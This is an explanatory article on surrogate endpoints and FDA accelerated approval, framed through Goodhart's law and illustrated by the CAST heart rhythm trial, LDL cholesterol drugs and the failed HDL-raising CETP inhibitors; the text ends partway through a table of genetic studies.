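# Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval as targets for optimization

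## What surrogate endpoints are and how drugs are approved on them

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a drug trial in place of the benefit patients hope to get from the drug. For example, people take blood pressure pills to avoid strokes and heart attacks, and their blood pressure matters to them only because it helps predict those events. Blood pressure falls within weeks, but strokes take years to happen, so companies test the pills by measuring blood pressure, and regulators accept the result. In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. Roughly half of the main trials supporting approval of new US drugs measure success with a surrogate.

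Approving drugs on surrogate endpoints has brought some very good drugs to patients years earlier. It has also put drugs on the market that improved the surrogate without helping patients, and a few that killed people.

### Endpoints and markers

An endpoint is what a trial measures to decide whether the drug works. A *clinical endpoint* directly measures how patients feel, function or survive, such as a stroke, a death or the ability to walk. A *marker* (FDA's usual word is biomarker) is any measured sign of disease or of a drug's action, such as a blood value or a scan. Most markers never serve as endpoints; researchers use them to choose patients for a trial or to watch for side effects. A marker becomes a *surrogate endpoint*, or surrogate, when a trial uses it in place of a clinical endpoint because researchers expect it to predict the drug's effect on that endpoint.

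The words "the drug's effect" are the most important ones there, because a marker can accompany an illness in untreated people while a drug that corrects the marker leaves the illness unchanged. Grey hair, for example, predicts death quite well, but dyeing it doesn't make people live longer. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a review from a US institute that assesses the value of drugs, stresses that a marker has to predict how the clinical outcome changes after treatment, and that correlation with the outcome is not enough.

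Blood pressure meets that standard. According to FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, many trials with a range of drugs have shown that lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) reduces the risk of stroke. The range matters because if only one kind of drug had lowered both blood pressure and stroke risk, it might have been preventing strokes through some other effect.

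### Why trials use surrogates

A trial can be much smaller and shorter if it measures a surrogate such as blood pressure instead of counting strokes. Suppose 1 in 100 untreated patients has a stroke each year, and a new pill prevents a quarter of those strokes. After a year, a trial with 1,000 patients on the pill and 1,000 on placebo would see about 7 or 8 strokes in the pill group and 10 in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the usual sample-size formula, the sponsor (the company behind the trial) would need roughly 10,000 patients for four years to have a good chance of detecting the benefit. But blood pressure can be measured in every patient, so a few hundred people followed for a few weeks are enough to detect an average fall of five points.

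Delay is expensive for drug companies because they file patents around the time of discovery, and the patent term runs while they test. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an overview from a US think tank, puts the cost of each extra year of trial at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, counting both the trial itself and the lost period of exclusive sales. Companies routinely pay over $100 million for a voucher that shortens FDA's review by four to six months. In some cases, a trial with a clinical endpoint would also be unethical, so a surrogate may be the only option.

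### The two routes to approval

FDA sorts surrogates by how much evidence supports them. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) describes the three categories FDA staff use. A *validated surrogate* has a clear biological rationale and clinical data showing that it predicts a specific benefit, and it can support regular approval, also called traditional approval. A *reasonably likely surrogate* has a strong rationale from biology or population studies, but clinical data do not yet show that it predicts benefit. It can support only *accelerated approval*, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before proving its benefit. A *candidate surrogate* is still being evaluated and cannot support approval.

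FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* shows which type of approval particular markers can support. Blood pressure, LDL cholesterol and hemoglobin A1c (a measure of average blood sugar over some months) are listed for regular approval. Removal of amyloid plaque from the brain in Alzheimer's disease and the amount of the protein dystrophin in the muscles of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy are listed for accelerated approval. Tumor shrinkage can support either, depending on the cancer, the size of the effect and the other treatments available.

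The routes differ most in what the sponsor must do after approval. With accelerated approval, the sponsor must run a *confirmatory trial* to verify the clinical benefit. Regular approval on a surrogate usually doesn't require one, because the benefit is officially considered established. *Premarket Evidence and Postmarketing Requirements for Real-Time Oncology Review Indication Approvals* covers 76 cancer approvals from 2018 to 2023 in which FDA began its review early. FDA required a study to confirm that the drug works for all 15 accelerated approvals. Of the 61 regular approvals, 33 had only surrogates as primary and secondary endpoints, and FDA required a confirming study for just one of the regular approvals that relied on surrogates.

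Several of the most famous surrogate failures involved drugs with regular approval, so the problem is not limited to the accelerated route. The heart rhythm drugs of the 1980s came to market before accelerated approval existed, and the diabetes drug rosiglitazone received regular approval in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar.

FDA's acceptance of a marker for regular approval also doesn't mean that researchers have tested it the way they have tested blood pressure. According to an overview by Institute for Progress, for most of its history the agency decided drug by drug, weighing biology, precedent and private discussions with sponsors, and rarely demanded a uniform level of statistical proof. The overview cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many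 trials) linking effects on the surrogate to effects on patients. Only 3 of the other 15 had consistently strong links. The absence of a published analysis doesn't show that a marker is bad, and FDA has its own data, but the evidence behind "validated" surrogates varies widely in practice.

### How accelerated approval began and what it requires

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 in response to AIDS. For decades, US law had required rigorous trials before a drug could be sold, and people with HIV were dying while the trials ran. In the 1980s, Robert Temple, an FDA official, had distinguished surrogates fit for full approval from those good enough for provisional use, and the new route was based on that distinction. The FDA used this route to approve early HIV drugs because of their effects on blood markers.

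To qualify for accelerated approval, a drug has to treat a serious condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The sponsor has to show an effect on either a surrogate endpoint or an intermediate clinical endpoint (an early clinical result) that is reasonably likely to predict the drug's benefit. After approval, the sponsor has to run a confirmatory trial. If the trial fails to confirm the benefit, FDA may withdraw the approval, and Congress strengthened that power in 2022.

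Everyone involved accepts that some of these drugs will turn out not to work. The argument for taking that risk is that patients gain time when a drug does work. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that Merck credits accelerated approval with bringing its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years early. They also cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs under accelerated approval had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months each. Merck has an obvious interest in its figure, but the gains from the best of these drugs are real. Accelerated approval has also become partly a way of financing drug development, which its founders did not plan. Small biotech companies can start earning revenue years before they could afford to finish a trial with a clinical endpoint.

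Confirmation does not always involve a clinical endpoint either. *Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (Craven, 2025) describes a study of 50 products for diseases other than cancer that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024. Nineteen had received regular approval by the time of the study, ten of them again on surrogate measures. For seven of the nineteen, the confirmatory trial used the same endpoint as the trial that supported the original approval. Ian Liu, who led the study, pointed out that the FDA cannot ask for further clinical trials once a product has regular approval, and that the manufacturer has little reason to volunteer one that might come out negative.

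### How common surrogates are

According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, FDA granted accelerated approval 278 times between 1992 and 2021, and about 200 drugs are now on the market under it. FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 approvals as of June 30, 2025. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, from the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, lists 344 by the end of 2024, probably because it includes vaccines, which a separate center within FDA handles. Of those 344, 189 had become full approvals, companies or FDA had withdrawn 45, and 110 were still unresolved. Both lists count each approved use of a drug separately, so the number of distinct drugs is smaller. In 2025, 11 of the 46 new drugs approved by FDA's main drug center received accelerated approval, according to the agency's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026).

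Surrogates are much more common than that overall, because regular approvals use them too. FDA approved 45% of new drugs on a surrogate between 2010 and 2012. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) covered 795 pivotal trials, the ones FDA mainly relies on, for drugs approved in three periods. Surrogates were the primary endpoint in 48% of the trials for drugs approved in 1995–1997 and in 59% for those approved in 2015–2017. The share with a plain clinical endpoint, such as death or hospital admission, fell from 44% to 23%, with symptom rating scales making up some of the difference.

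The evidence for a steady rise in reliance on surrogates is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues counted by approved use instead of by trial, the share based on surrogates alone had not changed significantly. *Novel drug approvals in 2020 continue trend of fewer preapproval pivotal trials* (Craven, 2022) reported a figure slightly under half for the new drugs of 2020. The shift is clearer in cancer. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) described a study of 385 adult cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025, in which most of the recent approvals on surrogates were regular rather than accelerated. The researchers object that this practice removes "the safety net of confirmatory trials".

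The variety of accepted markers has grown too. The table FDA first published in 2018 had 101 entries for adults and 56 for children. It now has more than 200, including uric acid in gout and antibody levels after a rabies vaccine.

### Goodhart's law and the pressure on a marker

The general worry about measures of this kind is best known from monetary policy. In the early 1970s the Bank of England's statistics seemed to show a stable relation between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money in the economy, and the Bank hoped to use it to steer the money supply. The relation promptly broke down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, concluded in 1975 that a pattern in past statistics is liable to fail when policymakers start using it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a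 target.

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. Any measure that people optimize in place of their real goal is a *proxy*, and a surrogate endpoint is one kind of proxy. A proxy can still work after long use as a target. Drug companies have targeted blood pressure for decades, with many kinds of drugs, and it still predicts strokes. We can't tell from Goodhart's law alone which measures will fail, or how far people can optimize them before they do.

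*Optimization pressure* is how intensively people search, select or adjust candidates to score well on a proxy. Drug developers apply it at nearly every step. A company picks a target in the body partly because drugs that hit it should move a marker the FDA accepts. Its chemists make many molecules and keep the ones that move the marker, or a laboratory stand-in for it, the most. Its doctors choose a dose partly by how much the marker responds, and they recruit patients whose marker has room to improve.

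There is decent evidence that drug developers direct their effort toward accepted surrogates. Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where 92% of approvals rested on short-term surrogates, with solid tumors, where 53% did. Blood cancers received 112% more private research funding. The two groups of cancers differ in other ways, but the study linked the funding gap to the shorter trials that surrogates allow. *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that drug developers consult FDA's table when they design trials and treat the markers in it as accepted, however thin the evidence behind them. When a company proposes a new surrogate, FDA expects early results showing that the marker responds to the company's drug. That rule is sensible, since a marker the drug doesn't affect would be useless as an endpoint, but it means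 that drugs and markers are chosen partly to suit each other.

This can all happen without anyone cheating. A drug can have a large effect on a marker by acting strongly on the disease, or by some path that has little to do with it. Selecting drugs on the marker alone favors both kinds and ignores any harm they do elsewhere in the body. That may hardly matter when there are only a few candidates and the marker is close to the cause of the illness. So far, the slowness and expense of the search have kept the number of candidates down, but AI systems that design drugs could change that. What happens to a surrogate when the search for drugs that move it becomes much stronger?

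## Heart rhythm drugs and the CAST trial

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to protect them from sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then showed that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate. CAST is still the standard warning about surrogate endpoints, partly because, unusually, every patient in the comparison had already responded to the drug.

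### Why doctors expected the drugs to save lives

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle, and the damaged heart often produces extra beats, which most patients don't notice. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die than those with few. Maloney (1989) noted in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that this was true regardless of how well the heart pumped. A causal link was plausible because an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping and the patient dies within minutes. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, were very good at suppressing extra beats, so doctors concluded that the drugs should prevent sudden deaths.

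The last step of that argument was the weak one, because frequent extra beats might only be a sign of the real trouble, a badly scarred heart that is liable to fail anyway. Few doctors worried about this. The cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that many thought the benefit was so obvious that a placebo trial would be unethical.

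The focus on extra beats also influenced which drugs researchers studied. The British cardiologist John Hampton gave an example in the James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of medical trials. In 1979 his team found that beta-blockers, which slow the heart, had little effect on arrhythmias (abnormal rhythms) after a heart attack, so they lost interest in the drugs. A Norwegian trial soon showed that one beta-blocker prevented deaths in these patients.

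Hampton's team, judging drugs by their effect on arrhythmias, had meanwhile given up on a kind of drug that saves lives and moved on to lorcainide, which is in the same class as flecainide. In a small trial begun around 1980, lorcainide reduced serious arrhythmias but probably killed some patients. Of the 48 patients on it, 9 died, against 1 of 47 on placebo. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in fifty. The team still attributed the gap to chance because they had not set out to measure deaths. Several journals rejected the paper, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results did not appear until 1993.

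### Approval and use

The FDA accepted suppression of extra beats as evidence that a rhythm drug worked, but experts disagreed at the time about whether this was enough. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent advocate of the theory that extra beats trigger sudden death, had written that only a minority of patients needed treatment. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of a conference that the FDA and drug companies organized to settle what trials should measure. The companies supported the cardiologist who led the conference and who, by Holman's account, repeatedly prevented critical discussion. The conference chose to measure extra beats rather than deaths, although several FDA staff acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee a benefit. Leefmann takes Holman's account as correct without testing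 it.

Doctors prescribed the drugs more widely than FDA had approved. According to Maloney, FDA had approved encainide and flecainide for life-threatening arrhythmias, and for milder ones that caused symptoms if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. The drugs were already known to make some patients' rhythms worse. FDA had not approved them to prevent death in people with symptomless extra beats. But US doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, and the companies marketed these two heavily, with advertisements that played down the danger to heart rhythm. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them.

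### How the trial worked

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, sponsored CAST. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, 27 centers began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to randomize 4,400. Eligible patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild or no symptoms.

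Patients first went through a run-in phase, in which doctors openly gave them encainide, flecainide or moricizine and counted their extra beats with a portable recorder. If a drug suppressed the beats, the investigators randomized the patient to keep taking that drug or switch to a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 patients who had started the run-in by March 30, 1989. Of these, 1,727 had responded and been randomized, 1,455 of them in the encainide and flecainide part of the trial.

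All the patients compared in CAST, including those on placebo, had responded to their assigned drug during the run-in, so the two groups differed only in whether they kept taking it. This makes it very hard to argue that the drugs didn't move the marker enough or that too many patients failed to respond, as a drug's defenders can when it fails in an ordinary trial. The design also favored the drugs, because patients who died or couldn't tolerate treatment during the run-in never entered the comparison.

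### Deaths in the two trials

An independent board monitoring CAST reviewed the results in April 1989, and within days the investigators stopped the part of the trial testing encainide and flecainide. They published those interim results that August. The final analysis of the two drugs, summarized by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), covered slightly more patients, with the same average follow-up of ten months. The 1989 report counted nonfatal cardiac arrests together with arrhythmic deaths, so the two reports' arrhythmia figures are not directly comparable.

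| Report | Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Arrhythmic deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| 1989 | All deaths | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| 1991 | Arrhythmic deaths | 43 of 755 (5.7%) | 16 of 743 (2.2%) |
| 1991 | All deaths | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

The drugs killed about one extra person for every 22 who took them for ten months, according to the 1989 figures. In the trial's final analysis, fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and nonfatal rhythm problems were about equally common in the drug and placebo groups, so a doctor watching for these milder problems would have had no reason to stop the drug.

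Moricizine had shown no clear sign of harm by then, so the investigators continued with it alone in a trial called CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they changed the entry rules to enroll patients at higher risk, with weaker hearts and more recent heart attacks, and allowed a higher dose. They also added a comparison group to the run-in. In its first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment. The first trial could not have detected an early excess like this, because everyone in its run-in took a drug.

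Patients who got through the run-in did not clearly benefit either. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of an arrhythmia, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). Chance could easily explain that difference. The investigators stopped the trial early after calculating that completing it would have less than an 8% chance of showing a survival benefit.

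### How the drugs could kill while suppressing extra beats

Flecainide blocks the channels that let sodium into heart muscle cells. The electrical signal for each heartbeat depends on that inflow to spread, so the drug slows the signal. It also lengthens the time a cell needs before it can fire again, and both effects help suppress arrhythmias.

In muscle that is short of blood, however, the signal already travels slowly and unevenly. The drug can slow it so much that it stops along one path but continues slowly along another. By the time it returns to where it started, the muscle there has recovered and can fire again, so the signal keeps circling. This circling, called re-entry, can make the heart beat dangerously fast and end in fibrillation. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, consider this the likely explanation for the deaths in CAST.

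A count of extra beats can't reveal this danger, because it is recorded on an ordinary day and the fatal loop may start months later, when part of the heart muscle runs short of blood. The same action on sodium channels that reduced the extra beats also endangered the patient.

The evidence for this mechanism is good but indirect, and the investigators wrote in 1991 that the cause of the extra deaths was unknown. In *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues linked the danger to a type of heart attack that often leaves living muscle with a poor blood supply, where re-entry should be most likely. But re-entry probably doesn't explain every death. Heart problems other than arrhythmia killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo, many through shock after a new heart attack. Flecainide also weakens the heart's contractions,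 which may have made those attacks harder to survive.

### Patients who responded were healthier to begin with

Only 3.9% of CAST patients on placebo died in the first year, a lower rate than in earlier studies of heart attack survivors, according to *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991). The run-in is probably part of the reason. A later analysis compared 1,778 patients from the two trials whose extra beats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The first group had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest, or 34% lower after adjustment for differences such as pumping strength and earlier heart attacks.

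A doctor in ordinary practice could easily have credited flecainide with prolonging lives, because among patients taking it, those whose extra beats disappeared would tend to outlive those whose beats persisted. Seeing the harm required comparing responders who kept taking the drug with responders who stopped. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a drug improves the surrogate and patients with a better surrogate do better, yet the drug still harms patients.

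### How many people died in ordinary use

Popular accounts give very large death tolls. In the book *Deadly Medicine*, Thomas Moore claimed that rhythm drugs killed more than 50,000 Americans in two years. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* repeats an estimate that they killed more Americans every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. About 47,000 Americans died in action in that war, so this estimate is nearly double Moore's figure of about 25,000 a year.

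A rough calculation gives a much lower number for encainide and flecainide. In the 1989 report, the drugs added 4.6 deaths per 100 patients over ten months, or about 5.6 per 100 in a year. If all 200,000 users had faced that risk, the drugs would have killed about 11,000 people a year. But many users had not had a recent heart attack, and some took the drugs for rhythm problems in the upper chambers of the heart, which are usually less dangerous. If a quarter of users resembled CAST's patients and the rest came to no harm, the drugs would have killed just under 3,000 people a year. Moore's figure covers rhythm drugs in general, so it could be right only if the older drugs also killed many people. That is possible, but CAST didn't test them.

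Anderson, Pratt and colleagues checked Moore's claim against national statistics in *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide* (1997). US deaths from coronary disease fell in a straight line, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990. The rate didn't rise above the line as sales of the new drugs grew, or drop below it when sales collapsed. They calculated that 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year would have been visible in the statistics.

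However, total sales of rhythm drugs did not grow when flecainide and encainide arrived, which suggests that doctors were largely switching patients from older drugs. If the older drugs were just as deadly, the switch would have left the national death rate unchanged. The study is therefore good evidence that the two new drugs did not add tens of thousands of deaths to the national total, but weak evidence that rhythm drugs as a group were safe. A few thousand extra deaths a year from the new drugs would fit both CAST and the national figures.

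### What changed afterward

Doctors and regulators reacted quickly. In April 1989, FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors to use encainide and flecainide only for life-threatening arrhythmias. Anderson and colleagues found that sales of drugs in this class fell by 75%. According to Pink Sheet's *Lilly Decabid and Knoll Rythmol Use Should Be Limited to Lifethreatening Arrhythmias*, Robert Temple told an advisory committee that FDA also planned to withhold approval of two similar drugs for milder arrhythmias with symptoms, because there was too little data to rule out a result like CAST's.

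FDA continued to consider counts of extra heartbeats, and it approved moricizine for life-threatening arrhythmias while CAST was still testing the drug. According to Pink Sheet, the evidence included a comparison in which extra beats fell by at least 70% in about 66% of patients on moricizine. The same was true of about 37% of patients on placebo, so the count was also a very noisy measure of a drug's effect.

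Doctors gradually turned to implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a fatal rhythm, to prevent sudden death. Trials with death as the endpoint have shown that the devices save lives.

Flecainide is still a common treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, in people without significant structural heart disease. Karakasis and colleagues think doctors have applied CAST too broadly, since most of its patients had recent heart attacks and weakened hearts. They cite several observational studies in which selected patients with stable coronary disease did well on flecainide. But in the largest of these studies, patients with obstructed arteries did worse on flecainide's class of drugs than on the alternative drug sotalol. None of the studies randomized patients, so anyone relying on them could be repeating the old mistake of crediting the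 drug for the survival of healthier people.

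## Cholesterol and HIV: markers that held beside markers that failed

Two markers can predict the same disease equally well but differ in whether changing them with drugs helps patients. Drugs that lower LDL cholesterol have prevented heart attacks for decades, but drugs that raise HDL cholesterol have mostly not helped patients, and one killed people. In HIV, the amount of virus in the blood has reliably shown whether new drugs work, but the count of CD4 immune cells has not.

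### LDL cholesterol

Cholesterol travels through the blood inside particles. Some low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles get stuck in artery walls, where they help form the fatty plaques that cause heart attacks. A patient's LDL cholesterol is the amount of cholesterol that LDL particles carry in the blood, measured in millimoles per liter (mmol/L) or milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). One mmol/L is about 39 mg/dL.

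Statins block an enzyme that the liver needs to make cholesterol. The liver responds by producing more LDL receptors, which pull LDL out of the blood. Ezetimibe stops the gut from absorbing cholesterol, and PCSK9 inhibitors disable a protein that destroys LDL receptors. According to *Working towards full eradication of lipid-driven cardiovascular risk?*, high-dose statins lower LDL by 30–50%, and a 2015 trial showed that adding ezetimibe to a statin prevented further cardiovascular events (mainly heart attacks and strokes).

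Statin trials provide by far the most evidence. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* reports the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration's pooled results from these trials. For each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL, major coronary events fell by 24%, strokes by 15%, the two combined by 22%, and deaths from any cause by 10%. The reductions compound, so a fall of 2 mmol/L should prevent about 39% of major coronary events and strokes combined.

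Lowering LDL continued to help at lower levels. The Heart Protection Study gave 20,536 people simvastatin or a placebo. Lowering LDL from about 4 to 3 mmol/L prevented roughly a quarter of nonfatal vascular events, and *The effects of cholesterol lowering with simvastatin on cause-specific mortality* reports that lowering it from 3 to 2 prevented the same proportion.

As with blood pressure, the case for LDL cholesterol as a marker is strong because different kinds of drugs give similar results. Statins, ezetimibe and PCSK9 inhibitors act at different places in the body, but all lead the liver to clear more LDL. *PCSK9 inhibition* lists an analysis of about 132,000 patients with existing cardiovascular disease. For each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL, heart attacks fell by 15% with high-dose statins, 12% with ezetimibe added to a statin and 10% with a PCSK9 inhibitor added, with overlapping margins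 of error.

Those figures are smaller than the statin group's, probably in part because the PCSK9 trials lasted only two or three years and the benefit builds up over time. The analysis found no clear effect on deaths for ezetimibe or PCSK9 inhibitors, so the evidence for them is mainly that they reduce heart attacks. A separate analysis, *Lipid-Targeted Atherosclerotic Risk Reduction in Older Adults*, pooled 29 trials in people aged 75 and over and found 26% fewer major vascular events per 1 mmol/L reduction, with no significant difference between statins and other drugs.

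Recent trial results still support LDL cholesterol as a marker. Inclisiran, which stops the liver from making PCSK9, reduced cardiovascular events in the headline results of a large trial, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026). FDA approved enlicitide, the first PCSK9 inhibitor in pill form, in July 2026. *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that the approval rested on two trials in which the drug cut LDL by 56% and 59%.

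Nobody has yet shown that enlicitide prevents heart attacks. Kausik Ray, a professor at Imperial College London who has led several cholesterol trials, expects that it will. Ray told Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, that lowering LDL through five different pathways has already shown benefits. That enlicitide will prevent heart attacks seems fairly likely, since injected drugs that target the same protein do.

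The exceptions include niacin, fibrates and bile acid sequestrants, older drugs that lowered LDL without consistently reducing cardiovascular risk. The most alarming was torcetrapib, which lowered LDL by a quarter but raised the death rate. Its developers, however, were mainly interested in its effect on HDL.

### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles can carry cholesterol back to the liver, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reports that in one Danish population, HDL cholesterol levels 17 mg/dL lower were associated with a 70% higher rate of heart disease after adjustment for other risk factors. Raising HDL looked like the obvious next step after statins.

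A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into LDL and related particles, so blocking it should raise HDL and perhaps lower LDL. The idea came from Japanese families with mutations in the CETP gene, who had very high HDL and reduced LDL, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021). That review comes partly from NewAmsterdam Pharma, which develops a CETP inhibitor. Pfizer's CETP inhibitor, torcetrapib, raised HDL by up to 90% and lowered LDL by up to 42% in healthy volunteers, according to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*.

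Pfizer then tested torcetrapib in a trial called ILLUMINATE, which randomized 15,067 people with cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. Everyone took atorvastatin, a statin, at a dose meant to bring LDL below 100 mg/dL, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%.

But the torcetrapib group had major cardiovascular events at a 25% higher rate (hazard ratio 1.25, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44) and deaths from any cause at a 58% higher rate (hazard ratio 1.58, 1.14 to 2.19). The trial stopped on December 2, 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* puts the absolute increase at 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 points for deaths, or about one extra death for every 250 patients.

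Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium and excrete potassium. Patients on the drug whose potassium fell by more than the median had a higher risk of death, though the investigators only looked for this pattern afterward. Blocking CETP probably didn't cause these effects. *High-Density Lipoprotein* notes that torcetrapib also raises blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP.

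*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that those side effects would have had to be implausibly large to hide a real benefit from HDL, because they would have had to cancel a 25% benefit from lower LDL and a 75% benefit from higher HDL, and then add the observed harm. This arithmetic is crude, since a 25% cut in LDL would prevent perhaps 15% of events at most in patients whose LDL was already under 100 mg/dL. Still, a five-point rise in blood pressure would normally add only about 10% to cardiovascular events, so it couldn't have hidden a large benefit. Aldosterone might have done further damage, and ILLUMINATE could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

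### The later CETP drugs

Other companies were developing similar drugs that largely avoided torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure, so their trials were a cleaner test of raising HDL.

| Drug | Trial | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | ILLUMINATE | up 72% | down 25% | 25% more |
| Dalcetrapib | dal-OUTCOMES | up about 40% | little change | no significant difference |
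| Evacetrapib | ACCELERATE | up 133% | down 31% | no difference |
| Anacetrapib | REVEAL | up 104% | down 18% (all cholesterol outside HDL) | 9% fewer (coronary events) |

Dalcetrapib comes closest to testing HDL alone, and *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports no significant link between the rise in HDL and cardiovascular events. In *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues found that 12.9% of patients on evacetrapib had an event over 26 months, against 12.8% on placebo. Anacetrapib did help, but according to Nurmohamed and colleagues, its benefit was about what a statin would give for the same fall in non-HDL cholesterol, so doubling HDL apparently added nothing.

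The evacetrapib result is also hard to reconcile with LDL as a surrogate, because a 31% fall in LDL cholesterol should have prevented some heart attacks. Nurmohamed and colleagues blame the short follow-up, but there may be another reason. Arterial damage seems to depend on the number of LDL and related particles, and anacetrapib reduces the amount of cholesterol inside each LDL particle. If evacetrapib does the same, LDL cholesterol would fall further than the number of particles. Even a good surrogate can exaggerate a drug's benefit in this way.

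NewAmsterdam Pharma designed its CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, to lower LDL instead. The European Commission approved it for high cholesterol in September 2026, nearly twenty years after ILLUMINATE stopped. It was the first CETP inhibitor approved anywhere. secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026) notes that the company must still supply final results from its outcome trial, PREVAIL.

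PREVAIL, a trial of obicetrapib in over 9,500 patients, had not reported results by early December 2026. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) expects an interim result in the first quarter of 2027. The company says obicetrapib reduced cardiovascular events by 23% in two earlier trials combined. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025) covered only 2,884 patients for one year.

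### Genetic tests of causation

People with high HDL tend to be slimmer and to exercise more, so HDL could be a sign of good health without causing it. Researchers can check this with *Mendelian randomization*, which here means comparing people who inherited a gene variant that raises HDL with people who didn't. Parents pass on such variants more or less at random, so carriers should resemble non-carriers in diet and smoking. If HDL protects the heart, carriers should have fewer heart attacks, by roughly the amount their extra HDL would predict. The method assumes that the variant affects the heart only through HDL.

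*CANHEART*, which discusses whether HDL is a specific risk factor for heart disease, gives the results of the best-known study, by Benjamin Voight and colleagues (2012). The table adds the Danish work on ABCA1, a gene in which some mutations lower HDL. A ratio of 1 means no difference in risk.

| Inherited difference | Ratio expected from population data | Ratio found (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
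| LIPG variant, raises HDL | 0.87 | 0.99 (0.88–1.11) |
| Many variants that together raise HDL by one standard deviation | 0.62 | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |
| ABCA1 mutations, lower HDL by 17 mg/dL | 1.70 | 0.93 (0.53–1.62) |
| Many variants that together raise LDL by one standard deviation | 1.54 | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) |

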